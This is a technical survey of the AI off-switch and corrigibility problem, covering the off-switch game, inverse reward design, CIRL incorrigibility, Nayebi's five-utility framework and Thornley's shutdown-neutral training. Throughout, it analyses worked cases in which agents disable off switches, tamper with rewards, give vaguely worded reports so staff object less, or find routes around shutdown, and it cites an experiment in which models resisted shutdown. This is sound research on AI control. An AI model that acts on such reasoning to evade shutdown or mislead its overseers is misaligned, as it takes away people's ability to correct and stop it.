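The agents described so far mostly maximise a single function, Û, as if it were certainly right. Another approach is to give the agent several candidates for U, each with a probability. The agent tries to maximise U without knowing which candidate is right, and treats what people do as evidence. An off signal is then evidence that the plan is bad, so the agent may itself prefer to stop.

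### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot has a plan with true utility u. The human knows u, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can do one of three things:

- Act: carry out the plan without asking, disabling the off switch if necessary. This yields u.
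- Shut down: this yields 0.
- Propose the plan and wait: the human either lets it go ahead, which yields u, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

To compare the options, let G be the expected benefit of the plan, which counts u where it is positive and 0 elsewhere. Let L be the expected harm, which counts the size of u where it is negative and 0 elsewhere. Acting is worth G − L. If the human stops exactly the harmful plans, waiting is worth G, because the harm never happens. The gain from waiting over the better of the other two options is:

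G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L)

If G is larger than L, the robot would otherwise have acted, and waiting saves it L. If L is larger, it would otherwise have shut down, and waiting gains it G. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that both benefit and harm are possible (Theorem 1 in the paper).

In the archive, suppose the agent assigns probability 0.8 to a candidate that counts only storage, under which bulk deletion is worth 10. It assigns 0.2 to a candidate that also counts needed files, under which bulk deletion is worth −20. G is then 8 and L is 4, so acting yields 4 and waiting yields 8.

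An agent that can't learn more about U can replace its candidates with their average, which is 4 for bulk deletion, and behave the same way, so it gains nothing by asking. The same is true if the "human" is really a random process, such as lightning that strikes good and bad plans equally often, because the agent only has reason to defer when the human's answer depends on u. Waiting for a random process yields some fraction of the average, which is never more than the agent would get from the better of acting and shutting down.

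This also gives the agent a reason to keep people informed, which the indifferent agents lacked. Suppose that when the agent reports its plans openly, staff stop nine in ten harmful plans and one in ten good ones. Proposing an openly reported bulk deletion is then worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 4 = 6.8. After a vague report, staff leave the agent on nine times in ten, whether the plan is good or bad. Even if the vague report saved time and raised the value of a good deletion to 11, proposing it would be worth only 0.9 × (0.8 × 11 − 0.2 × 20) = 4.32.

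### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose staff give the wrong answer with probability q, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is now worth 8 · (1 − q) − 4q = 8 − 12q. This is more than the 4 from acting only while q is below one third. In general, an agent that would otherwise act prefers to wait when:

q < L / (G + L)

The limit falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident that bulk deletion is worth 10:

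| Confidence | Value of acting | Value of waiting if staff never err | Highest error rate at which the agent waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

An agent that is fully confident in its Û expects asking to be worse than acting if there is any chance that staff will err. Suppose the true value of the deletion is −20 and staff miss the problem one time in ten. An agent with 0.8 confidence proposes the deletion, so the company expects to lose 2, while an agent with 0.99 confidence deletes without asking and the company loses 20. Overconfidence in the storage-only Û therefore stops the agent from deferring, even though staff are just as good at spotting the problem.

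The human's decision is final in the off-switch game, whereas the agent decides again at D2 in the three-step model, but the condition is the same. After an off signal, continuing has negative expected utility exactly when q is below L / (G + L), so the agent asks when it would accept a refusal. Nalisnick points out the further assumption that the agent carries out the plan it showed the human, which may be hard to enforce.

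The agent can also learn from the answer. With 0.8 confidence and a 10% error rate, an off signal raises its probability that bulk deletion is harmful from 20% to 69%. If it faces the same choice again, proposing the deletion is worth 1.4, so it chooses the listed files, which are worth 4. None of the indifferent agents could correct Û in this way. But a mistaken approval lowers the probability of harm to 2.7%, which lowers the limit on q to about 5%. If nobody notices the damage, the agent deletes in bulk next time without asking.

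Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that the human lets the plan go ahead is:

π(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u/τ))

Here τ measures how noisy the human's decisions are. If τ is 10, a plan worth −2 goes ahead 45% of the time and a plan worth −20 only 12% of the time. If the robot's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is:

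σ² · E[π′(u)] − |μ| · P(C)

C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when approval depends more strongly on how good the plan is. The second term is what the robot would lose if people overruled it at random. The paper gives a toddler alone in a self-driving car as an example of someone the robot shouldn't defer to. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do, and the toddler pressing a big red button would be little evidence of whether the car was making a mistake.

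This model of human error suits some mistakes less well than others. A vague report can hide a loss of 20 as easily as a loss of 2, so staff are no more likely to notice the larger loss. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs et al., 2017) drops both the normal distribution and this pattern of errors. It shows that the robot's choice depends on just five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each case. Waiting is better than acting when correct refusals prevent more harm than mistaken refusals lose in benefit.

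For the archive agent, staff who catch every harmful plan prevent 4 points of expected harm. If they also refuse more than half of the good plans, they lose more than 4 of the 8 points of expected benefit, and the agent stops asking. The earlier guarantee for obedient agents held however often vigilant people objected, but an agent that defers because of uncertainty may ignore people for being too cautious.

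*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the robot in Wängberg and colleagues' model never learns the human's preferences. It proves the original results again using machine-learning models that learn from preferences, so the robot's uncertainty comes from the data instead of an assumed distribution.

### Treating the written utility as evidence

The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 have to come from somewhere. One source is the function the designer wrote. In Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, the agent treats that function as evidence about U instead of as U itself. It assumes that the designer chose a function that works well in the situations the designer had in mind:

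P(written function | true function) ∝ e^(k · V)

V is the true utility of the behaviour that the written function produces in those situations, and k measures how good the designer is at choosing. The agent combines this with its prior, its probabilities before it sees the written function, to work out how likely each candidate is to be the true function.

Suppose an engineer can write either a function that counts only storage or one that also penalises the loss of needed files. The engineer tests the agent on archives of temporary files that nobody needs. Both functions produce the same behaviour there, so the engineer's choice of the storage-only function gives the agent no evidence about whether the company cares about needed files. If the agent began with a 20% probability that it does, it keeps that probability and has a reason to ask.

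Now suppose the test archive contained needed files. The storage-only function would have led the agent to delete in bulk, which is worth 10 if the company cares only about storage and −20 if it also cares about needed files. The other function would have led the agent to delete the listed files, which is worth 4 either way. With k at 0.2, an engineer who cares only about storage writes the storage-only function 77% of the time, and one who also cares about needed files writes it 0.8% of the time. After seeing the storage-only function, the agent lowers its probability that the company cares about needed files from 20% to about 0.3%. It then deletes in bulk without asking, unless staff err less than 0.5% of the time.

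That is sensible if the engineer looked at the test results. If the needed files were in the test archive but the engineer never checked what happened to them, the agent mistakes an oversight for approval. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers' errors is simple and leaves out systematic mistakes.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world where a robot has to reach a target, preferably over dirt instead of grass. The designer's maps contained no lava, so the written reward didn't penalise it, but lava covered 5% of the test maps. A robot that took the reward literally could drive straight through the lava. A robot that used inverse reward design could detect that the training maps gave no evidence about lava, and mostly avoided it. The method also worked when the designer gave the robot only 50 raw measurements of each square, with no direct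 indicator of lava. Avoiding lava was much harder when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

A robot that is uncertain about its reward won't necessarily act carefully. If it maximised its average reward over the candidates, it would ignore how much the candidates differ. The robot in these experiments instead judged each route by its worst result across a sample of candidates, and chose the route whose worst result was best. An archive agent that did this would choose the listed files, which score 4 under both candidates, over bulk deletion, which can score −20.

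Planning for the worst case has two drawbacks. It depends on the zero point of each candidate, so the designer has to choose a baseline, such as staying put or the behaviour seen in training. It also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, including what the paper calls "a giant pot of gold". The paper therefore suggests using the remaining uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the agent treats these rewards as independent evidence about one true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the true reward only has to be among the candidates to which the agent gives some probability, whether or not the designer could have written it.

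### When none of the candidates is right

That last condition is the main weakness of the approach. Suppose the archive agent is unsure how much the company values storage, so its candidates assign bulk deletion a utility of 8, 10 or 12. No candidate makes the deletion harmful, so L is 0 despite the agent's uncertainty. The agent has to treat every off signal as a mistake by staff, so it never asks before deleting, no matter how many signals it receives.

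*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game where this kind of error is disastrous. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. An agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, and the agent gives each a probability of one half. In 10% of cases, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the agent believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the human can tell the agent about θ will change its choice.

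If θ is 1, the risky action really loses 50. In 5% of cases, the error occurs and θ is 1, which contributes −2.5 to the expected result. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the human can't make the total positive by giving better orders. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores it for the same reason.

Carey then hard-codes the agent to obey shutdown instructions. The human can now order the safe action and, if the agent takes the risky route anyway, order it to shut down. This yields 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the other 10%, or 0.9 on average. But if the faulty agent can find a route on which it never receives the shutdown instruction, it takes that route, and the human again faces an expected loss.

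These examples don't contradict Theorem 1, which assumes that the agent's probabilities are right. Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant for cases where the designers got something wrong, so it shouldn't depend on a correct prior and reward function. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that overrides the rest of the system. The agent would also need to have no incentive to remove it.

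### An agent that has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the agent's only evidence about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with other sources of evidence might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. Researchers call the general version of this objection the problem of fully updated deference. If the agent defers only because people know something it doesn't, it has no reason to defer once it has learned everything it can from them.

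Suppose the archive agent can read the company's file-access logs and believes they are 99% accurate about whether a deletion would do harm. If the logs indicate that bulk deletion is fine, the agent's probability of harm falls from 20% to 0.25%. It would then ask staff only if they erred less than 0.5% of the time. An agent that foresees this may also resist being shut down before it has read the logs.

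If the logs are that accurate, the company benefits, because deciding from the logs alone is worth 7.88 on average, while asking staff is worth 6.8. But suppose the agent's model treats any file that nobody has opened for a year as unneeded, and the company has to keep old tax records. The agent then uses the logs to conclude, confidently and wrongly, that the records are unneeded, and it dismisses staff's objections as errors.

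A designer can't solve this by making the agent's uncertainty impossible to resolve. If nothing people do is evidence about U, an off signal isn't either, so the agent will treat it as it would a lightning strike and maximise the average of its candidate utility functions.

A common reply is that the objection isn't a separate problem. An agent with a good prior and a good model of people ends up close to U, so it does little harm by acting alone. An agent without them has the fault that Carey describes, but it may still defer for a long time before learning enough to stop, which gives people a chance to notice the fault. This reply seems right, but it implies that the approach is least dependable when people most need an off switch. Before the agent has learned much, it defers because it is unsure. Later, when it is more capable and more confident, its deference depends on whether the designers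 chose the right prior.

### When the agent knows things the human doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each of them private information. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these results:

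| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person can still prevent the crash worth −5, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So under the best policy the assistant bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and the person and the assistant want the same thing.

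If the person knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant can always ask without losing anything. But Garber and colleagues prove that telling the person more can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three operating systems, the assistant asks about all code when the person sees only the first digit of the version number, but about only one of the two types of code when the person sees the full number. The extra detail allows a better division of labour, which raises the average result from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send one more message can also reduce how often it asks, from always to almost never.

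In these examples, less deference leads to a higher shared payoff, but Garber and colleagues warn that the payoff function may not capture everything the person wants. The extra 0.75 in the first example is a gain in Û, but it is a gain in U only if Û counts everything that matters about running code without permission.

Garber and colleagues also find limits to the agent's reason to keep people informed. When a person decides only on what they can see for themselves and doesn't consider why the agent is asking, giving them more information can make the expected result worse, so the agent may benefit from withholding it. All of these results come from small, constructed one-round games, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often similar situations arise in practice.

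### Agents that avoid information

Theorem 1 resembles a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) argues that an AI agent may not meet Good's assumptions, one of which is that the agent maximises expected utility. Some decision theories instead give extra weight to bad outcomes, and designers may want this in a cautious agent. An agent that follows such a theory sometimes avoids evidence because the evidence might mislead it.

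For example, suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 4 or −20, and staff err 5% of the time. Asking has an expected value of 1.4, so an ordinary agent asks. A risk-averse agent might start from the worst outcome and multiply each possible improvement by the square of its probability. For this agent, asking is worth:

−20 + 0.975² × 20 + 0.475² × 4 ≈ −0.09

The agent therefore shuts down without asking, to avoid the 2.5% chance that staff approve a harmful plan. In the archive, the only loss is some useful work. If shutdown could be disastrous, as it might be for an agent that runs a cooling system, the same caution could lead the agent to avoid asking because people might mistakenly tell it to stop.

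Good's theorem also assumes that the agent is certain to update its probabilities correctly. Neth notes that exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real agent can at best approximate it. If the agent gives any probability to updating wrongly, there is some decision in which it should turn down free information. This breaks the theorem's guarantee, but it doesn't show such decisions are common. An agent whose errors are rare and small would still gain by asking in most of the cases in this section.

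Misleading signals are a more ordinary problem. Neth describes an assistant, Rob, who may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5. If a bad phone line makes Rob mishear yes as no, or no as yes, more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is better. Rob can therefore lose the incentive to defer even when Alice is perfectly rational.

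Asking also takes people's time. Garber and colleagues credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing that the original results hold only if human feedback is free. When the archive agent has 0.99 confidence and the staff never make mistakes, it gains only 0.2 by asking, so it stops asking if the staff time for a question is worth more than that.

### The price of a broad prior

A broader prior is an obvious remedy for overconfidence, but it can stop the agent from ever acting without permission. Suppose the designer makes the archive agent assign each plan, however harmless it looks, a 0.1% chance of doing 10,000 points of damage in a way nobody has thought of. L is then at least 10 for every plan. Acting without permission is never worth more than 0, so the agent always asks or shuts down.

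This restores deference without anyone having to list the possible harms. But the agent now asks about the listed files too. They are worth 4, and staff wrongly refuse them one time in ten, so the company loses an average of 0.4 each time the agent asks, plus the time staff spend answering. Nalisnick warns that an agent that always assigns some probability to harm gives up the benefits of automation. Frequent questions could also make staff careless. If their error rate rose from 10% to 40%, an agent with 0.8 confidence and no reserve for unknown harms would have a reason to stop asking.

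The reserve doesn't improve the agent's choice of plan either, because it casts equal doubt on every plan. The agent still proposes bulk deletion, which scores highest under its other candidates. An agent with no idea what the company wanted could only propose plans at random. If it chose among the four archive plans, with the usual chances of an off signal, the company would lose about 4 points on average.

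Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulation where a robot serves many customers and gets a noisy indication of what each one wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty was exactly what results from correctly combining that indication with its prior. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, especially when it had more actions to choose from. The researchers conclude that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

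Carey doubts that designers can make a prior broad enough. An agent can't consider every possible world and every possible utility function, so its designers will have to use shortcuts, any of which can leave out the candidate that matters. The limits on inferring preferences from behaviour apply here too, because the agent needs assumptions about how people make mistakes before it can learn anything from what they do.

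### How an agent interprets an off signal

An uncertain agent relies on three approximations: its prior, its model of how people make mistakes, and the rule it uses to update the prior based on that model. Suppose staff signal shutdown after the archive agent proposes bulk deletion, and the agent can still choose what to do at D2. The table shows how the agent responds when we change one approximation at a time.

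| Agent | Probability of harm before the signal | Probability of harm after the signal | Expected utility of carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes that staff err 10% of the time | 20% | 69% | −10.8 |
| Has a more confident prior | 1% | 8% | 7.5 |
| Believes that staff err 40% of the time | 20% | 27% | 1.8 |
| Updates only a quarter as far as it should | 20% | 32% | 0.3 |

Only the first agent stops. The others are also uncertain about U, and they received the same correct signal from the same staff. A designer could make the third agent stop by giving it accurate records of past staff decisions, and the fourth by improving its calculations. The second would need one more independent objection to agree, and by then it could have finished the deletion.

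## Ranking obedience above the task

An agent that values obedience and task results in the same units obeys an off signal only if it values obeying more than whatever it could gain by continuing. A designer can instead rank obedience above the task, so that no task result makes up for disobeying. Another option is to train the agent to have no preference about when people shut it down.

### An impossibility result for a single reward

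Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, begins with an agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward. Its world has three features:

- After shutdown, the reward is 0 forever.
- The agent can tamper with its reward, replacing every later reward with a constant more than twice the highest genuine one.
- Some catastrophic states earn a positive reward because the designer's approximation is wrong about them.

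Such an agent refuses to shut down as long as it expects a positive total reward from continuing, and it tampers whenever it can. It accepts a catastrophe if a large reward follows. Nayebi concludes that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every world of this kind.

The result is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that tampering is worth more than any genuine reward. Under that assumption, it also rules out Nayebi's own proposal, which adds five utilities into one number. The published version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) argues that large gaps between the weights avoid the problem. But the agent still maximises one number, and the game in the positive theorems has no action that rewards tampering so highly.

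### Five utilities and their weights

That game is the off-switch game with private information on both sides, and the agent can also send a message. Nayebi scores the result with five utilities:

1. Deference, U1, is 1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts or shuts itself down.
2. Switch access, U2, is 0 if the agent leaves the chance that the switch works unchanged, and falls to −1 as that chance changes.
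3. Truthfulness, U3, is 1 if every sentence the agent sends is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact, U4, is 0 if the agent leaves a chosen list of abilities unchanged, such as the ability to shut it down, and falls to −1 as they change.
5. Task utility, U5, lies between −B and B.

The agent maximises α1·U1 + α2·U2 + α3·U3 + α4·U4 + α5·U5, where each weight is larger than the next. The gaps between the weights must be large enough that lower-weighted utilities can't outweigh a higher-weighted one.

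To find the gap for deference, we compare the worst case of waiting with the best case of acting. An agent that waits gets at least α1 − α3 − α4 − B·α5, even if it lies, has the largest possible impact and fails at the task. An agent that acts gets at most −α1 + α3 + B·α5. The difference between these is the first of three margins:

Δ1 = 2α1 − 2α3 − α4 − 2B·α5 (waiting over acting)

Δ2 = 2α3 − α4 − 2B·α5 (truth over lies)

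Δ3 = |c_min|·α4 − 2B·α5 (no impact over some impact)

c_min is the mildest nonzero impact penalty. If all three margins are positive, the best policy always waits, tells the truth and avoids impact, and only then pursues the task (Theorem 1). The margins don't include the weight α2 because an agent that waits has already left the switch alone.

Theorem 2 covers an agent that has learned these utilities imperfectly. Let ε be the uniform error of the weighted sum, and let η be the planning error, the utility the agent loses by planning badly. A failure means that the agent acts without approval, shuts itself down, lies or has an impact. Then:

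P(failure) ≤ C · (η + 4ε), where C = 1/Δ1 + 1/Δ2 + 1/Δ3

Each kind of failure costs the agent at least the corresponding margin, so an agent that loses little utility can't fail often.

Suppose B is 1, c_min is −0.5 and the weights are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.1. The margins are 2.8, 2.8 and 0.3, so C is about 4.05. With perfect planning, the bound allows failure in up to 16% of cases for a utility error of 0.01, and up to 1.6% for an error of 0.001. The factor of 4 in the bound can be halved, because an agent that exactly maximises a function with uniform error ε loses at most 2ε. The same argument then gives limits of 8% and 0.8%.

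Most of C comes from the small low-impact margin. Cutting the task weight from 0.1 to 0.01 raises that margin to 0.48 and lowers C to about 2.75. But the best and worst task results then differ by only 0.02 points. An error of 0.01 can shift the comparison between two plans by that much, so the agent could choose the worst plan that meets the safety conditions.

### Testing the guarantee

The abstract of Nayebi's paper states a bound for when each utility has a small mean-squared error, but the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error. Suppose the learned function is exact for 99,999 of 100,000 plans. The remaining plan disables the switch, and the learned function scores it 7 instead of its true −6. Plans that wait for approval score at most 6.1, so the agent disables the switch. The mean-squared error is 169/100,000, or 0.00169. If the largest error were that small, Theorem 2 would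 limit failures to 2.7%. The published version keeps both the abstract's wording and the theorem's assumption.

The extension to several rounds, Theorem 3, has a more restrictive condition. A choice now can also change later rewards, so each margin must exceed the most that later rewards could change:

Δ > 2 · B_max · γ / (1 − γ)

B_max is α1 + α2 + α3 + α4 + B·α5, and γ is the discount on future rewards. The low-impact margin is at most α4, while B_max is more than 4·α4 because α1, α2 and α3 are each larger than α4. The condition therefore requires α4 to exceed 8·α4·γ/(1 − γ), which is possible only if γ is below 1/9. A reward two rounds away then counts for at most about 1% of an immediate one.

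Satisfying all three margins lowers the limit on the discount factor to 1/11, or to about 0.015 with the weights in the example. Nayebi's appendix gives a limit of 1/3 when c_min is −1, on the grounds that a designer can raise α4. But raising α4 far enough also means raising the three weights above it. For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping rewards to a smaller range. Clipping can help only for discount factors up to one half, because a margin can't be larger than the whole range of rewards.

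Even when the condition holds, the bound grows quickly with the number of rounds. A failure in round three lowers the agent's utility by only γ² times as much as one in round one, so an agent can be nearly optimal and still fail in later rounds. With the example weights, a γ of 0.01 and perfect planning, limiting failures to 1% over three rounds requires a utility error below about 2 × 10^−8.

Theorem 3 also guarantees that people will benefit if g, the lowest expected task utility when nothing fails, is at least B. Since task utility can't exceed B, g must equal B, and the formula then allows no error. This happens because the proof compares the agent with a shutdown that might itself be worth B. If shutdown always scores 0, as in the archive, a similar argument requires only that the probability of failure be at most g/(B + g).

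The theorem also covers a gradual loss of control, measured from 0 to 1. The chance that the loss exceeds λ in T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/2T). Because λ can't exceed 1, this bound is never below 61% for one round or 95% for ten, so it guarantees very little.

Nayebi also considers agents whose values an attacker has overwritten. No program can decide for every agent and environment whether the agent will ever break the safety conditions, so Nayebi proposes checking only a limited number of steps. The check runs the agent repeatedly and passes it if it breaks the conditions in fewer than a quarter of the runs. An agent that breaks them in one run in ten would usually pass.

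The 2025 version called the framework "implementable", but the published version calls it a "complete formal solution" and adds that it is not ready to use on current language models.

### The archive agent with five utilities

Dividing the archive's Û scores by 10 brings them into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose every sentence in the vague report is true. The false alarm counts as a lie and loses the agent 4 points, so the agent won't choose it. Each of the other plans earns 6 points for waiting and telling the truth, so the agent chooses between them based on their low-impact and task utilities.

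The choice then depends on which abilities the low-impact utility protects. The table gives the expected contribution of the last two utilities in two cases. In the first, the protected abilities don't include recovering old files. In the second, they do, and the penalty is 0.5 for deleting the listed files and 1 for a bulk deletion.

| First decision | Files not protected | Files protected |
|---|---|---|
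| Listed files only | 0.036 | −0.414 |
| Bulk deletion | 0.010 | −0.090 |
| Bulk deletion, vaguely reported | 0.081 | −0.819 |

If the files are not protected, the agent writes the vague report and the company expects to lose 18. The agent waits for permission and says nothing false, but it still benefits from a report that makes staff less likely to object.

Nayebi says in the published version that the low-impact utility blocks true statements that mislead people into irreversible outcomes. It blocks the vague report here, but it also discourages the agent from deleting the listed files, because the weights let no task result compensate for a protected loss. The agent now proposes the bulk deletion openly, because staff will probably refuse it. To protect only the files that matter, the designer would have to know which ones the company needs, which is the part of U missing from Û.

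### No preference between short and long runs

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, takes a different approach, motivated by theorems about agents with complete preferences. Such an agent can be indifferent between a short run and a long one, but any improvement to either ends the indifference. If it is indifferent between a short run that frees 4 GB and a long one that frees 10 GB, it must prefer a long run that frees 11 GB to the short one, and may resist shutdown to get it. With ten short runs and ten long ones, and no ties within either group, the agent can be indifferent in at most 10 of the 100 pairings of a short run with a long one. A related theorem shows that more patient agents will give up more now to influence the shutdown button later.

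The correction term ψ is calculated to produce this balance. Thornley instead proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences, like those of the manager who couldn't rank the founder's letters against the customer recordings. The agent should have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is a complete run of the agent, and two runs have the same length if shutdown comes after the same number of steps. The agent prefers better runs to worse ones of the same length, but it never prefers a run of one length to a run of another, however much better that run is.

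Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. This makes POST easier to train than a general aversion to resisting shutdown, which would require the agent to learn what people count as resistance.

Real choices usually affect the *probability* of each length. Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads to a rule called Neutrality+. An ordinary agent ranks an option X by the first of these sums, and a neutral agent by the second:

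Expected utility: Σ p(l | X) · u(X | l)

Neutrality+: Σ u(X | l)

Here l is the length of the run, and u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that length. The rule applies when all the options being compared could lead to the same lengths. It leaves out the probabilities of those lengths, so the agent has no reason to give up anything for a longer or shorter run. In the archive, a run that staff stop is worth 0 and a completed one is worth 4, 10, 9 or 1. The agent chooses the openly reported bulk deletion, as it would with an exact ψ.

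Like ψ, the rule uses an expectation that depends on whether the agent survives, so it can lead the agent to manage the news, as in the compression example.

A more basic limitation appears at D2. After an off signal, stopping gives a short run and carrying on gives a longer one. If the agent can ignore the signal without giving anything up, and ignoring it is certain to work, a POST agent chooses between the two at random. The design only prevents the agent from making sacrifices to resist, so people need a shutdown mechanism that the agent can't bypass without a sacrifice. Thornley also limits the proposal to shutdown and doesn't claim that these agents would accept new goals or build other systems that stop.

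Agents with incomplete preferences can also make a series of trades that leaves them worse off. An agent could swap the letters plus some free storage for the recordings, and then swap the recordings for the letters alone. To avoid such losses, it might complete its preferences, and it would then no longer satisfy POST. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but Thornley only needs it to be possible to train agents to do it.

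### Training agents to choose at random

The training method, called DReST, puts an agent through the same small world many times without letting it remember its earlier choices. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, describe the reward for collecting a coin of value c in the i-th run:

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here k is the number of available lengths, and a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this one. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so the reward falls if the agent has chosen this length more than its share of the time. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect in a run of this length, removes the advantage of longer runs.

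Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long run eight times out of ten. Choosing another long run multiplies its reward by 0.73, while choosing a short one multiplies it by 1.37. An agent with memory could alternate between the two, but one without memory does best by choosing each length with equal probability.

The designer has to estimate m, though Cullen and colleagues note that a rough estimate is enough. For example, with two lengths, 32 runs and a λ of 0.9, the best policy chooses the long run about 54% of the time if the designer's estimate of m for the long run is half the true value, and about 61% of the time if it is a tenth. In contrast, an error in ψ that is large enough to matter changes the agent's choice completely.

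*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al., 2025) first tested the method on simple agents, each trained in a single grid world. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grid worlds and tested them on 200 others. The team measured usefulness as the share of available coins that an agent collected for the length it chose, and neutrality as the randomness of that choice, which is at most 1 when there are two lengths. With two learning algorithms, the agents scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness, 11% and 18% higher than agents with an ordinary reward, and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality. An agent that chose the same length 79% of the time would score about 0.75 for neutrality.

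Cullen and colleagues also trained a language model on written descriptions of such worlds, and it scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality. But Thorstad points out that Cullen and colleagues measure performance relative to the length of the run. If a short run offers 2 coins and a long one offers 4, a perfectly neutral and useful agent collects 3 on average, while an agent that always chooses the long run collects 4.

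Neither usefulness nor neutrality directly measures whether a trained agent would make sacrifices to influence its own shutdown. Cullen and colleagues describe experiments in larger and more realistic environments as a priority.

### Small chances of surviving shutdown

Hudson objects that Thornley's agents treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty, and that the approach can reduce performance. Both problems arise because the approach leaves out the probabilities.

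Suppose staff have told the archive agent to stop, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the shutdown fails. The agent can use its last moments to write handover notes, which are worth 1 if it stops, or to prepare a bulk deletion, which is worth 10 if it survives. Otherwise, each is worth nothing. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would value the notes at almost 1 and the deletion at 0.00001. The neutral agent compares 1 with 10 and prepares the deletion.

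A designer could give long runs less weight, since Neutrality+ allows different weights for different lengths. But the weights have to stay fixed when the probabilities change. If the agent has a 90% chance of completing its run before the command and a one-in-a-million chance afterwards, no fixed weight suits both situations. If the weights changed with the probabilities, the agent would again have a reason to resist shutdown.

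The agent also wastes effort under normal conditions. If staff will almost certainly stop it at noon, it may still spend the morning preparing for the afternoon. This waste may be acceptable if it yields an agent that doesn't resist shutdown, but Hudson's objection shows that neutrality can affect what the agent does after it receives the command.

### Values that outrank others absolutely

Nayebi's weights work only if task utility stays within B. With the example weights, the low-impact margin disappears if task utility can reach 2.5 instead of 1, and the deference margin disappears at 15. If task utility has no upper limit, no finite weight is large enough.

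*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* therefore argues that obedience should outrank the task absolutely. It considers an agent whose utility is its task utility plus a fixed value for shutting down. If that value is high enough to make the agent stop when told to, it also makes the agent stop when told to stay on. So the value has to depend on the instruction, and to guarantee obedience it has to be infinitely larger than any task value.

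Ordinary numbers can't express this because they have the Archimedean property: enough copies of a small positive number always exceed a larger one. The paper instead uses lexicographic utilities, which work like alphabetical order. Each outcome gets a pair of numbers, the first for obedience and the second for the task. The agent compares the task numbers only if the obedience numbers are equal, so it prefers (1, 0) to (0, 1,000,000,000).

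The paper acknowledges that this ranking is hard to learn from preference data. A finite set of choices can show that people value obedience more than some large task gain, but not that they value it infinitely more. Current models also don't reliably treat higher-ranking instructions as binding. In the shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt normally takes priority.

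Absolute ranking also makes small differences in probability decisive. Suppose the archive agent expects 5% of its attempts to shut down to fail, and its obedience score is the probability that it never disobeys. It can raise that score by making an off signal less likely, so it would give up the entire task to lower the chance of a signal from 10% to 9.9%.

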